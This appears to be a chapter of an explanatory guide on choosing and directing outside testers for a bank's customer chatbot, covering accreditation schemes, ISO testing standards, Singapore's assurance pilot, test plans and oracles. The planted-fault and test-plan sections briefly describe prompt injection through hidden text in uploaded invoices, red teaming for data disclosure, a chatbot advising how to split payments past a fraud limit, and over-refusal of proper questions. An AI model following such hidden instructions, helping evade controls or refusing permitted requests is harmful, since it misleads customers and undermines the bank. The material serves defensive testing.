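In August 2026, CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits cybersecurity companies, launched an accreditation called Security Testing of AI. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions. Firms must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), or apply for both together.

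The standard requires firms to examine the whole system. For the bank's chatbot, this would include the standing instructions, document retrieval, the conversation's memory, the link to account records, and any other system that acts on the chatbot's output. This suits applications better than testing the model alone, because an attacker may find it easier to plant an instruction in a document than to defeat the model's own safeguards.

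But the accreditation covers security. A firm that holds it should be good at testing whether an attacker could make the chatbot reveal another customer's balance. It may not be skilled at testing whether the chatbot tells an honest customer the right transfer limit, or does so politely in Polish. The bank needs both kinds of testing and may have to hire two firms.

*Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) reports that four companies had the accreditation by 11 November: Capture The Bug, founded in New Zealand; Cyberis Reply and CyberLab, from Britain; and Swarmnetics, from Singapore. An outsourcer with no penetration testers would have to build a security team before it could qualify.

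A buyer could easily mistake another CREST scheme for this one, because both certificates carry the same logo. AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, introduced in July 2026, covers how responsibly a firm uses AI in its security tests, whatever system it is testing, rather than how it tests AI systems. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) lists the first ten firms to get it, and none of them is among Salivio's four.

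### ISO/IEC 17025 and the competence of laboratories

Outside computing, laboratories usually demonstrate their competence through accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. National accreditation bodies assess laboratories against it, and each accreditation lists the tests it covers. A software laboratory may therefore be accredited for conventional tests but not for evaluating a chatbot.

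A good testing firm could meet most of the standard's requirements for impartiality, staff, equipment and records. The requirements for methods and uncertainty are harder to meet. A laboratory must validate any method it develops, which means showing that the method measures what it is supposed to measure well enough for the intended use. It must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, or estimate it where a rigorous calculation is impossible.

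A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can prepare a sample with a known amount of lead, measure it many times and see how far the results stray from the true value. Other laboratories can measure the same sample and compare results.

No one can prepare a chatbot with a known failure rate among a bank's real customers. The testing method is also harder to define, because it includes the choice of questions, the instructions to the graders, the graders themselves and perhaps an LLM judge. A firm might show that its method works on one bank's chatbot, then find that it misses most of the faults in a hospital's.

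A standard method could save a firm some of this work, but the first one for generative AI is still being developed. In April 2026 Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard for benchmarking and red teaming, as Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) reports. Even a finished standard would only specify how to run such tests, and each firm would still have to show that it could run them properly.

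Uncertainty is difficult to estimate because much of it comes from human judgement. If two graders read the same 400 replies, and one finds 12 unacceptable while the other finds four, the failure rate is 3% or 1% depending on the grader. A conventional margin of error accounts for chance in which replies were sampled, but not for disagreement between graders or the possibility that the 400 questions were unlike those customers ask.

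Accreditation is also harder if the firm uses an LLM judge. UKAS (2026), Britain's national accreditation body, concluded that a single set of requirements drawn from ISO/IEC 17025 and related standards would be neither feasible nor appropriate for all the ways laboratories and certifiers use AI in their own work. Assessors have to look at the particular AI system and what the laboratory uses it for, so approval of an LLM judge for one kind of test should not automatically extend to another.

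A buyer can still ask the standard's two difficult questions. How does the firm know its method finds the faults it is looking for? How much would the result change if different people repeated the test? A firm that has had two teams test the same chatbot separately can answer the second question with figures.

### Britain's work on a skills framework

A skills framework, meaning an agreed description of what a competent AI assessor can do, could sit between exams for individuals and accreditation for firms. The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium is working on one in Britain, where the government is trying to develop a market for outside checks on AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out that effort.

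A framework could improve on the present choice if it described tasks rather than topics. A buyer learns much more from "can design a set of attacks for a banking chatbot, and explain which risks it leaves out" than from "understands red teaming", though assessing the task costs more than marking a multiple-choice paper because someone has to watch the candidate do it. The buyer can write a short list of such tasks for its own job without waiting for the consortium.

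### A trial on a system with known faults

A buyer can best judge a firm by watching it test something whose faults the buyer already knows. The bank could set up a copy of its chatbot with invented customer accounts, plant some faults, and pay each shortlisted firm to test it for two or three days. The faults should require different skills to find.

| Planted fault | What a tester must do to find it |
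|---|---|
| An old policy document gives the transfer limit as £2,500 | Check replies against the current requirement |
| About one reply in 20 advises splitting a payment to get round the limit | Ask the same question many times |
| The limit is right in English and wrong in Polish | Test in the customers' languages |
| Text hidden in an uploaded invoice makes the chatbot reveal its instructions | Try prompt injection through documents |
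| The chatbot sometimes quotes yesterday's balance | Compare replies with the account records |

The second fault is especially useful for distinguishing testers who have adapted to AI from those who have not. A tester who asks the question once has a 5% chance of seeing the fault, compared with 64% for one who asks 20 times.

The bank should give every firm the same information about the chatbot and keep the number of planted faults secret. It should also leave some features unchanged and count the false alarms, because a firm that reports everything as a problem will find all the planted faults but waste weeks of the developers' time. The reports matter as much as the number of faults found, and they should include the chatbot's replies and the number of attempts for each fault.

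The firm's ability to judge replies needs a separate test. The bank's staff can grade 50 real replies, including some they argued about, and ask the firm's graders to grade the same replies without seeing the bank's grades. If the two sides disagree about ten of them, the bank will learn a lot by asking the firm's graders for their reasons. Some of the disagreements may come from gaps in the bank's requirements.

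Planted faults tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones, so a firm may do better in the trial than in the real job. If the bank has kept an earlier version of the chatbot that failed with real customers, it can use that instead. A small trial also cannot separate firms with similar scores. Finding eight faults out of ten is not meaningfully better than finding seven, though it is much better than finding two.

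The result applies only to the people who took part, so the contract should name them, or at least give the bank the right to approve their replacements.

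## Writing the test plan and choosing the inputs

Once the bank has chosen a firm, the two agree on a test plan. The chatbot's plan can keep the headings of an ordinary software test plan, but the contents have to change, mostly because nobody can list everything that customers might type or everything that a good reply should contain.

### The ordinary plan and its standard

A plan for the transfer form could fit on a page. The requirement is that the form accepts amounts from £1.00 to £5,000.00. The main risks are that it lets through a payment it should stop or takes the money twice. The coverage target is every group of amounts and both sides of each limit, and the test environment is a copy of the form connected to dummy accounts. As well as exit criteria, the plan has entry criteria, which are the conditions for starting, such as the copy running and the dummy accounts holding the right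 balances. Testers also order the work by risk, so they run more tests for double payments than for a misaligned button, and run them earlier.

The international standard for this way of working is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, which three standards bodies first published in 2013 and have revised since 2021. Part 1 defines the concepts, Part 2 the processes, Part 3 the documents and Part 4 the techniques, including equivalence partitioning. Part 5 covers writing automated tests from a fixed set of action words. ISO (2013) based the processes on risk, so that testers concentrate on the most important functions, and intended them for any software development method.

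### The petition against 29119

Many testers disliked the standard. In August 2014, the International Society for Software Testing started a petition to stop it, with support from the context-driven testers who also object to multiple-choice exams. InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* (2014) reports the argument of one opponent, James Christie, that the standard required heavy documentation in advance, most of it wasted, and that ISO had ignored testers who disagreed. He also predicted that buyers and lawyers would write compliance into contracts, so firms would have to adopt the standard to win work.

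In *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119*, Kaner (2014) argued that a tester sued by a client over bad advice would struggle to convince a judge, even with good reasons for not following an ISO standard. He reasoned that the court would ask what a competent tester would have done, and that the standard would be a very persuasive answer.

Supporters replied that the standard was voluntary. Michael Bolton, a tester who wrote DevelopSense's *Frequently-Asked Questions About the 29119 Controversy*, called that disingenuous, because a regulator can make a voluntary standard compulsory by referring to it. Banks, a member of the British panel that follows the standard's working group, suggested in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections* that opponents take their objections to their national standards bodies. Bolton thought that process favoured whoever had the most determination and money. ISO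 kept the standard, but according to Bolton the petitioners had not expected to win and mainly wanted to put their disagreement on record.

The critics of scripts written in advance are right about chatbots, because a tester's best next question often depends on the last reply and a fixed script leaves no room to ask it. But good records matter even more for a chatbot than for a form. Unless the tester records the model version, the settings and the whole conversation, nobody can work out later what failed. A buyer should want a short plan and thorough records, and should not expect a contract clause about 29119 to secure good tests.

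### ISO's standards for testing AI

In November 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of testing AI systems that applies 29119 to AI (ISO, 2025). Its premise is that the existing processes and document templates work for any AI system. It adds AI-specific material, including tests of data quality and of models, specialist measures of coverage, and an example risk assessment. It also notes that 29119 supports both scripted and unscripted testing, which partly answers the petitioners' complaint. The document is 34 pages long (ISO, 2025), so it can only introduce most of these subjects.

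The parts that would help most with a chatbot are unfinished. ISO began work on Part 7, about red teaming, in April 2025. It lists Part 8, about systems that generate text from a text prompt, as under development, with a working group's draft. Singapore has promoted Part 8 as a way to make results from different testers comparable. Part 3, about verification and validation, is further along. ISO (2026) registered a second draft of it for formal approval on 6 February.

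Firms already use the series to market their services. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), from SGS, a large inspection and certification company, advertises testing "aligned with" 42119, including red teaming and chatbot testing, but lists the parts on those two subjects as under development. A buyer who sees "aligned with 42119" in a proposal should ask which part the firm means.

ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, is a quality model, a list of characteristics that an AI system might need. It extends ISO's general model for software with additions that include transparency, robustness and the ability of a person to intervene. The bank can use it to look for requirements it forgot to write, but the standard does not specify how transparent or robust a chatbot should be.

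### Requirements with gaps

The bank's form has two advantages: its requirement is nearly complete, and its input box accepts only amounts. Customers cannot use it to mention a bereavement, so nobody needs to decide how the form should respond to one.

Customers can type anything into the chatbot. Someone may paste in an email from a fraudster and ask whether it is genuine, or write half a question in Polish. The bank's only written requirement is that the chatbot tell customers about the £5,000 limit if they ask, which doesn't cover these cases. It doesn't even cover whether the chatbot may suggest splitting the payment in response to the landlord question.

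Before testing starts, the bank should sort the subjects customers raise into those the chatbot should answer, those it should decline and those it should pass to a person. The bank should also decide as many disputed examples as it can find. If it leaves this to the testers, they will end up setting the bank's policy on fraud controls.

Some requirements also need a minimum success rate. "The chatbot gives the correct limit" works as a requirement for a program that either does so or does not, but a chatbot may do so in 97 runs out of 100. Before seeing the result, the bank should decide whether 97 is enough. At 10,000 questions a day, a failure rate of 2% means 200 bad answers. The bank might tolerate that if the chatbot is vague about branch opening hours, but not if it misstates balances. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for government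 departments, similarly recommends testing in proportion to a system's impact.

### Two phrasings of one question

Equivalence partitioning and boundary values work on the form because the program only compares the amount with two limits. £200 and £300 follow the same path through the code. If the form accepts £5,000.00 and rejects £5,000.01, it almost certainly rejects £7,000 too.

Take two messages to the chatbot:

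- "Can I transfer £5,200 to my landlord today?"
- "rent's 5.2k this month, ok to send tonight?"

A tester would put both messages in one group, because both customers want to send more than the limit and should be told about it. But the chatbot first searches the bank's policy documents for passages close in meaning to the message. The first message may bring up the page on transfer limits, while the second mentions tonight and may bring up the page on payment times instead. The model would then read only that page and reply that payments made before 10 p.m. arrive the same day, without mentioning the limit.

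Suppose the chatbot leaves out the limit in 2% of replies to the first message and 40% of replies to the second. A tester who picks the first and sends it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no failure. Sending 20 different phrasings once each costs the same, and if half of them fail at the 2% rate and half at the 40% rate, the chance of seeing no failure drops to about 0.5%. Repeating a message measures how much the replies to it vary, but the tester needs new phrasings to learn how the chatbot handles the rest of the group.

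Boundary values are still worth trying, since the right answer still changes at £5,000. Testers should write them as customers do, such as "5k" and "five grand". But unlike the form, the model doesn't rely on a single comparison, so a correct reply about £5,000.01 is weaker evidence that it will handle £7,000 correctly.

The chatbot also has a boundary that the form lacks, between questions it should answer and questions it should decline. If the bank forbids investment advice, the chatbot should decline "Should I move my savings into shares?" but answer "What interest does my savings account pay?" Testers need questions close to the boundary on both sides, because a chatbot that declines everything about savings will pass every test for forbidden advice but be useless to savers.

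### What to cover instead of code

Developers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. Coverage is still useful for the software around the chatbot's model, but a tester learns almost nothing about the model from it, because the same code runs whatever the customer asks. Researchers have proposed counting the neurons that a set of tests activates, but a bank that rents its model usually cannot see those neurons.

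The plan can cover a list of risks, user groups, languages and situations. The bank might list six risks, four kinds of customer, three languages (English, Polish and a mixture of the two) and five situations, such as a first question, a late question in a long conversation or a blocked payment. That makes 360 combinations.

Pairwise testing, a technique from ordinary software testing, reduces the number of cases. Testers choose cases so that every pair of values appears together at least once, for example every risk with every situation and every language with every kind of customer. This plan needs at least 30 cases, and software can usually find a set close to that minimum. Each case then needs several phrasings. Pairwise testing will miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, say a business customer writing in Polish about a blocked payment, so testers should add by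 hand any such combination that worries the bank.

Even then, testers can cover the whole list and never discover that customers send photographs of their bills, if nobody thought of photographs.

### Singapore's pilot of outside testing

The best public account of how firms handle all this comes from Singapore. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brought together 16 testing firms and 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications. The results came out on 29 May, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025).

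The AI Verify Foundation set five ground rules. Each application had to use at least one large language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images, sound or video), and it had to be live or intended to go live. The testing had to be technical rather than a check of procedures. It had to cover the application as well as the model inside it, and the tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application.

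About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Britain, Germany and the United States. Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Ten served specialist staff, two served all staff and five served the public. A person checked or acted on the output in 12 of the 17. The bank's chatbot differs from most of them because it answers customers directly.

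Most of the testing firms were AI specialists. Parasoft, which makes tools for ordinary software testing, checked a coding assistant, and SoftServe, an IT services company, checked a hospital's summaries of medical reports. No crowdtesting company or specialist QA outsourcing firm took part. Of the 16 firms, 15 tested applications and one, Ragas, only gave advice.

The organisations deploying the applications chose which risks mattered most, and each pair of participants tested some of them.

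| Risk tested | Applications |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unstable output | 15 |
| Breach of regulations or internal rules for that use | 9 |
| Unsafe content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Security weaknesses | 3 |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

These counts add up to 50 choices of a risk to test. The foundation's chart shows another 15 that deployers rated a high priority but did not have tested during the pilot, so even willing participants left out almost a quarter of what they thought important. The counts for security and data disclosure are probably low because many of the tools were for staff, so they are a poor guide for a bank whose chatbot is connected to customers' accounts.

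Participants narrowed the risks in two ways. PwC and Standard Chartered, a bank, started from a long general list and rated each risk for the application, which leaves a record to show a regulator. Changi Airport and its testers started from what mattered to the airport and its passengers. This is faster, but someone may later have to justify leaving risks out. Our bank should probably do both, since a general list covers common risks such as data protection but is likely to miss more specific ones, such as those involving landlords.

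They then turned the risks into metrics. The airport measured false refusals, the share of declined requests that the chatbot should have answered. MIND Interview compared how often a recruitment tool favoured candidates of different sexes and races. The same metric name can refer to different measurements. A "faithfulness" score can mean that the source supports everything in a reply, or only that nothing in the reply contradicts the source. If a chatbot invents a £10 fee that the policy documents neither mention nor rule out, its reply fails by the first definition and passes by the second, so the plan has to state which one applies.

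#### Inputs, effort and difficulties

Testers got their inputs from four sources. The foundation's chart shows that ten applications were tested with simulated situations, nine with application-specific data, seven with red teaming and five with standard benchmarks (the last bar is mislabelled, but the text makes clear that it means benchmarks). Many pairs used more than one source.

Most testers used a few hundred test cases. PRISM Eval and Verify AI, which generated inputs automatically, used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the jobs took both sides' staff a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. The tests were small partly because participants spent so much of the time deciding what to test and how. Buyers may find this useful when planning schedules, because a quotation based on the number of test cases leaves out much of the work.

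Finding or generating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, in 13 of the 17 cases. Five pairs had trouble with a slow or unavailable connection to the application, and five with confidentiality, privacy or security. Four lacked records of what happened inside the application between question and answer, and four struggled to get enough time from subject experts. Only three reported trouble repeating their results, which is surprisingly few for systems whose output varies. One possible reason is that small, hurried tests leave little time for repeats.

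Some of the published counts disagree. The main report refers to three ground rules but lists five, and the AI Verify Foundation's web version gives the same five. The summary ranks application-specific data as the most common source of inputs, while the chart puts simulation ahead by one application. The text counts LLM judges in 14 applications, human reviewers in 13 and fixed rules in ten, but the table's totals are 13, 14 and nine. It is therefore unclear whether human reviewers or LLM judges were more common, but by either count at least ten of the 17 applications had both.

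A more serious limitation is that the organisers did not see the test results and had not asked for them. The pilot therefore shows how firms planned and ran their tests, but not how many faults they caught, whether red teaming found more than simulation, or whether the firm that used 100,000 inputs learned more than the one that used 300.

### The sandbox since the pilot

On 7 July 2025, the organisers turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, describes engagements of up to three months, each ending in a published case study or report. Participants get no regulatory approval. According to IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the organisers ask participants to publish the risks, methods, metrics, thresholds, difficulties and effort involved,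 but the results stay confidential, as in the pilot.

The sandbox's baseline is IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines with matching testing tools. It covers four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Participants can skip any that do not apply, though the organisers would like to know why. These four are a sensible minimum for the bank, but they leave out some of its chatbot's possible failures, including false refusals and advice on getting round the transfer limit. The organisers suggest that participants also consider risks specific to their use.

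By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The latest group had 13 applications, so the total probably includes the pilot's 17. They include an accounting application with autonomous agents, a voice system that trains medical students and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Only three of the pilot's applications had included agents.

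Most of the lessons published so far are about local context. KBTG, the technology company of a Thai bank, had its internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai typed in Roman letters. A plan that listed only "Thai" and "English" would have missed the last two. Fourtitude, a Malaysian company, had a customer service chatbot tested for the Starter Kit's four risks and for sensitivities about religion, race, politics and royalty. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025) reports that guardrails, the filters on what goes into and comes out of a model, cannot simply be copied from one setting to another. The same is probably true of test inputs.

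Fourtitude had also put a customer service chatbot through the pilot, with a different testing firm. If it was the same product, comparing the two sets of findings would provide valuable evidence of whether two testers find the same faults. The results are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them.

### Where the inputs come from

Each source reaches some of what customers may type and misses the rest.

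| Source | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | General risks such as toxic content, with scores that buyers can compare | The bank's own products, rules and customers |
| Historical data | Real wording, and how often each question comes up | New products, rare events, and questions people would only ask a machine |
| Synthetic cases | Many variations at low cost, including rare ones | Whatever the person or model writing them did not imagine |
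| Simulated users | Long conversations, and customers who misunderstand or change their minds | Much of the oddity of real people |
| Red teaming | Failures that someone can cause on purpose | How often ordinary customers meet a failure |
| Crowdtesters | Local languages, devices and ways of speaking | Customers with their own money at stake |

Historical data is the best place to start, and the bank has plenty in its call notes, search queries and chats with human staff. Staff must remove personal details first. They should also expect some questions to change, because people write more curtly to a chatbot than to a person and may ask it things they would be embarrassed to ask a cashier.

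Synthetic cases fill the gaps, but testers can easily fail to make them hard enough. Verify AI had a language model generate questions from the document that a road safety chatbot used for its answers. These questions test whether the chatbot can find what is in the document. But a customer may well ask about something the document leaves out, which is when a chatbot is most likely to invent an answer. Resaro took 100 typical queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant and added missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic. The bank's testers could do the same by removing the amount from a question or giving the wrong account type.

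To create simulated users, Guardrails AI worked with Changi Airport's staff to invent types of passenger, then used people and language models to produce many prompts for each. A simulated customer can keep a conversation going for 20 turns at almost no cost. But language models tend to write clear and patient messages, so testers should compare the simulated messages with real transcripts before trusting them.

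Red teamers look for inputs that break the system, either by hand or with another model that generates attacks. Knowing how the system works helps them. For example, when Advai attacked a fact-checking application, it refined its attempts once it knew what each step passed to the next. If 40 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the results show that these 40 attacks work and that an attacker could find them. But 4% is only the success rate of this team's attacks, and the failure rate for ordinary customers could be far lower. For the same reason, the plan should keep attacks separate from the random sample of customers' questions used to estimate the failure rate.

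Crowdtesters can find problems that nobody in the office would think of. Applause's testers, for example, found a chatbot misreading "romantic". But they are paid and use invented accounts, so they may not write like a customer whose rent is due. To test how real customers write, the bank needs a limited release that staff monitor. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports a pilot for NIST, the American standards institute, that evaluated seven applications through model testing, red teaming and field testing, since none of these can replace the others.

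### A plan for the bank's chatbot

The plan below is for a first release. The thresholds are examples, and the bank should set its own according to the harm each failure could do.

**System:** the chatbot for questions about accounts and transfers, with a dated model snapshot and fixed versions of its settings, instructions and policy documents.

**Languages:** English, Polish and a mixture. Every threshold applies to each language separately.

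| Risk | Inputs | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts about limits, fees or timing | 300 questions per language, sampled from past chats and translated where needed | Share of replies with a wrong or missing fact that matters | At most 2% |
| Help in getting round a fraud control | 30 phrasings of an over-limit request, 10 runs each | Share of replies that suggest splitting the payment | At most 1% |
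| Disclosure of another customer's data | 20 hours of red teaming on invented accounts | Confirmed disclosures | None |
| Obeying instructions hidden in an upload | 60 altered invoices and letters, 5 runs each | Replies that follow the hidden text | None |
| Refusing a proper question | 200 permitted questions close to forbidden subjects | Share refused | At most 5% |
| Failing a customer in trouble | 60 simulated conversations about fraud, debt or bereavement | Share in which the chatbot offers a person within two replies | At least 95% |

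The testing firm needs access to a test copy of the chatbot that can take about 2,500 messages in a week, invented customer accounts, logs of the full prompt and the passages retrieved, and past chats with personal details removed. It also needs written permission for the attacks and a day a week from someone who can rule on the bank's policy.

**Entry criteria:** the bank has ruled on the disputed examples, including the landlord question, and 20 trial messages produce complete logs.

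Under the exit criteria, testing ends when testers have run all the planned inputs and either the chatbot has met every threshold or a named executive has accepted the shortfall in writing.

**Unplanned work:** a fifth of the testers' hours, for following up surprises.

The rule about languages prevents a good average from hiding poor results in one language. If a tenth of questions are in Polish and the chatbot gets 10% of those and 1% of the rest wrong, its overall failure rate is 1.9%, which would pass a 2% threshold.

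This plan is larger than most of the work in Singapore's pilot. People must grade 1,400 replies for the first, second and fifth risks, which takes about 47 hours at two minutes each. The simulated conversations take another five hours at five minutes each, and the red teaming takes 20. The total is about 72 hours, not including time to write questions, check translations or investigate failures. If this is too much work for the bank, it should drop a language or a feature from the first release and keep the remaining tests at full size.

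## Deciding whether an output is correct

Under the bank's plan, people will grade 1,400 of the chatbot's replies, and they need some basis for each grade. Testers could check the transfer form by subtracting the transfer from the old balance and comparing the result with the new one. The chatbot's replies are free text that could be right or wrong in many ways, and the graders have only a short requirement to judge them against.

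### The oracle problem

Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give the standard definition of the oracle problem as the challenge of telling what a system should do from what it should not, for any given input. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a small function that checks whether a year is a leap year. If a tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false", the tester can only confirm the answer by knowing that 1900 was not a leap year. The calendar's rules settle that case, but for most programs the right answers take a lot of effort to work out in advance.

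Comparing the output with a stored answer works when only one output is acceptable, as with the balance or the label on an IT support ticket. It fails for the landlord question. "The most you can send in one transfer is £5,000" and "Sorry, that's over our £5,000 limit" are both acceptable, but a stored answer can match only one of them. In the earlier example of a 50-token reply, exact comparison would fail about 92% of runs, whether or not the replies were correct. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued". One request can have a range of acceptable responses, which may depend on who is asking.

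Testers therefore use substitutes that check part of what makes a reply correct or estimate its overall correctness. The substitutes, roughly in order of increasing cost, are rules, checks on intermediate steps, metamorphic tests, similarity scores, LLM judges and human experts. Kaner argues in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that oracles are heuristics, useful tools that sometimes lead to the wrong decision. A buyer should ask which wrong decisions each substitute tends to cause.

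### Rules

A program can check some conditions without understanding the reply. DevelopSense gives the example of a cosine, which always lies between -1 and 1, so a tester who sees 4.2 knows it is wrong without knowing the right value. The bank can use the same idea for customers' data. No reply should contain another customer's account number, and because the test accounts are invented, a script can search every reply for all the other numbers in seconds.

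Rules are a poor way to check meaning. If a script requires every reply to the landlord question to contain "£5,000", it will fail "the limit is five thousand pounds" and pass "you can send all £5,200, because the £5,000 limit no longer applies". Someone reading the failures can correct the first mistake in a minute, but the second hides a bad reply among the passes, so testers should read a sample of those too.

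Rules work much better when the output is in a formal language such as code, as one pair of companies in Singapore's pilot found. NCS, a technology services company, had built Sunshine.Coder, an assistant that uses language models to refactor Java programs, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. Parasoft checked the results with Jtest, its tool for finding known weaknesses in ordinary Java code. AI Verify Foundation's *NCS X Parasoft* (2025) describes how the companies compared the number and severity of issues before and after refactoring, using two models on a mature batch-processing system and a rough prototype of an online shop.

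The conventional test oracle still worked because a rule against unchecked input applies to Java code whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The work took eight weeks, with less than one full-time person from Parasoft and part-time help from four NCS developers. The more advanced model did better, and the prototype needed more detailed prompts than the mature system. The companies did not publish the issue counts, so outsiders cannot tell how large either difference was.

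Jtest examined the code without running it, so the comparison did not test whether the refactored programs still did the same job. If refactoring removed the £5,000 limit from the bank's transfer form, the issue count might even fall. Running an ordinary regression suite on the old and new versions would catch the missing limit.

The companies also put Jtest's findings into the prompts and reported more precise fixes. But they measured the improvement with Jtest, so the score partly reflects how well the model followed Jtest's list. A second analysis tool, whose findings the model had not seen, would have been a fairer check.

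### Checks on intermediate steps

Some applications produce free text but have intermediate steps with right answers. Changi General Hospital's summariser, for example, takes reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to an American guideline. The hospital had been scoring whole summaries with a popular open-source metric and wanted to know whether it could rely on the scores. The AI Verify Foundation points out that such a metric can give every fact equal weight, although a wrong polyp count may make the entire summary useless.

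SoftServe, the testing partner, separated the facts from the recommendation. The hospital's experts had recorded the right answers for about 100 past reports. The guideline works as a decision tree, so SoftServe could write it as a Python program. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) lists the checks that scripts then made:

- whether the extracted facts matched the experts' facts
- whether the recommendation matched the experts' recommendation
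- whether the facts were consistent with each other, since a report with no adenomas (a type of polyp) cannot have a largest adenoma
- whether the recommendation followed from the guideline.

None of this needed an LLM judge, although SoftServe used an LLM to help extract facts for the evaluation. The two teams spent about 30 hours on testing.

Their most useful finding was that the summariser sometimes made the right recommendation after extracting the wrong facts. This can happen when different facts lead to the same advice. If the guideline gives the same follow-up interval for three small polyps as for four, the summariser can miscount them and still recommend the right interval. Anyone who checked only the recommendation would pass that summary, but the same miscount could lead to the wrong advice for another patient.

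The oracle had its own defects. SoftServe's Python version of the guideline lacked some edge cases, and nobody checked the experts' answers for consistency during the pilot. The hospital had also changed its prompt slightly to make the application output the facts in a structured format, so the scripts tested a slightly different application from the original.

The bank can do something similar with the chatbot's document search. If the logs record which passages the search returned, a script can check whether the page on transfer limits was among them. When the page is missing, developers know to look at the search before rewriting the model's instructions. But even when the search returns the right page, the reply can omit or misstate what it says, so someone has to grade the reply too.

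### Metamorphic tests

A tester who cannot say what the right output is may still know how changing the input should affect it. Checking outputs this way is called metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models, 70 of which use it to test the models. In the paper's worked example, a system labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The tester enters "The movie is good", then changes one word to make "The movie is excellent". The system should give both sentences the same label. If the labels differ, at least one must be wrong, and the tester does not need to know which.

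For the landlord question, the bank's testers could make three changes:

- Raise the amount from £5,200 to £5,300. The chatbot should still point out the limit.
- Lower it to £4,800. The limit should no longer be an obstacle.
- Change the customer's name from Emma to Agnieszka. The advice should stay the same.

Changing the name is especially useful because testers can detect unfair treatment without first agreeing on an ideal reply. Software can also generate such tests in bulk. LLMORPH, one tool in the survey, has 36 such relations and uses a language model to rewrite the inputs.

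The relation has to be true, though. "Excellent" is stronger than "good", and while that difference doesn't matter when the system has only three labels, it would matter if the system gave star ratings. A careless rewrite can therefore cause a failure that is the tester's fault.

A system can also be consistently wrong. If the chatbot tells everyone the limit is £2,500, it will pass the tests with £5,300 and with the new name, though the £4,800 test should catch it. SelfCheckGPT, another method in the survey, has the same weakness. It asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement between the replies as a sign the model is making things up, so it will miss anything the model makes up every time.

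Random variation causes false alarms too. If the chatbot leaves out the limit in 10% of its replies regardless of the customer's name, 18% of pairs will differ (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A tester who ran each version once could easily mistake such a difference for discrimination. It is better to run each version many times and compare how often the limit is left out. A judge model or a person usually has to decide whether each reply mentions it.

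### Similarity scores

If the bank has a reference answer for each question, software can measure how close each reply comes to it. A simplified version of word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE shows the problem with such scores. For example, the reference answer might be "You can send up to £5,000 in a single transfer".

| Reply | Words that also appear in the reference | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
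| You can send up to £2,500 in a single transfer | 9 of 10 | No |
| The most we allow per payment is £5,000 | 1 of 8 | Yes |

Other scores measure how similar two texts are in meaning. The software turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This should score the correct reply above more accurately. But two sentences that differ only in an amount are about the same subject, so their scores can be close even when one would mislead a customer.

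Similarity is more useful for measuring stability. In the pilot, Standard Chartered used cosine similarity to check whether its application for drafting emails to wealthy clients produced similar drafts from the same inputs. A low score does not prove that a draft is wrong, but it is a good reason to read it. The AI Verify Foundation's table lists similarity measures for only five of the 17 applications.

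### LLM judges

An LLM judge takes the customer's question, the chatbot's reply and instructions, and returns a grade. It can identify "five grand" and "£5,000" as the same limit and grade thousands of replies overnight. This makes it the first affordable oracle on the list that can assess meaning.

Mughal and Bilal distinguish how an oracle reaches its verdict from what gives the verdict its authority. A judge might rely on the bank's policy, on criteria from a person, or only on what it learned in training. They reviewed 83 studies in which LLMs write or act as oracles for software, and just over half involved no specification. If a developer disputes a verdict reached without one, the tester has little to support it.

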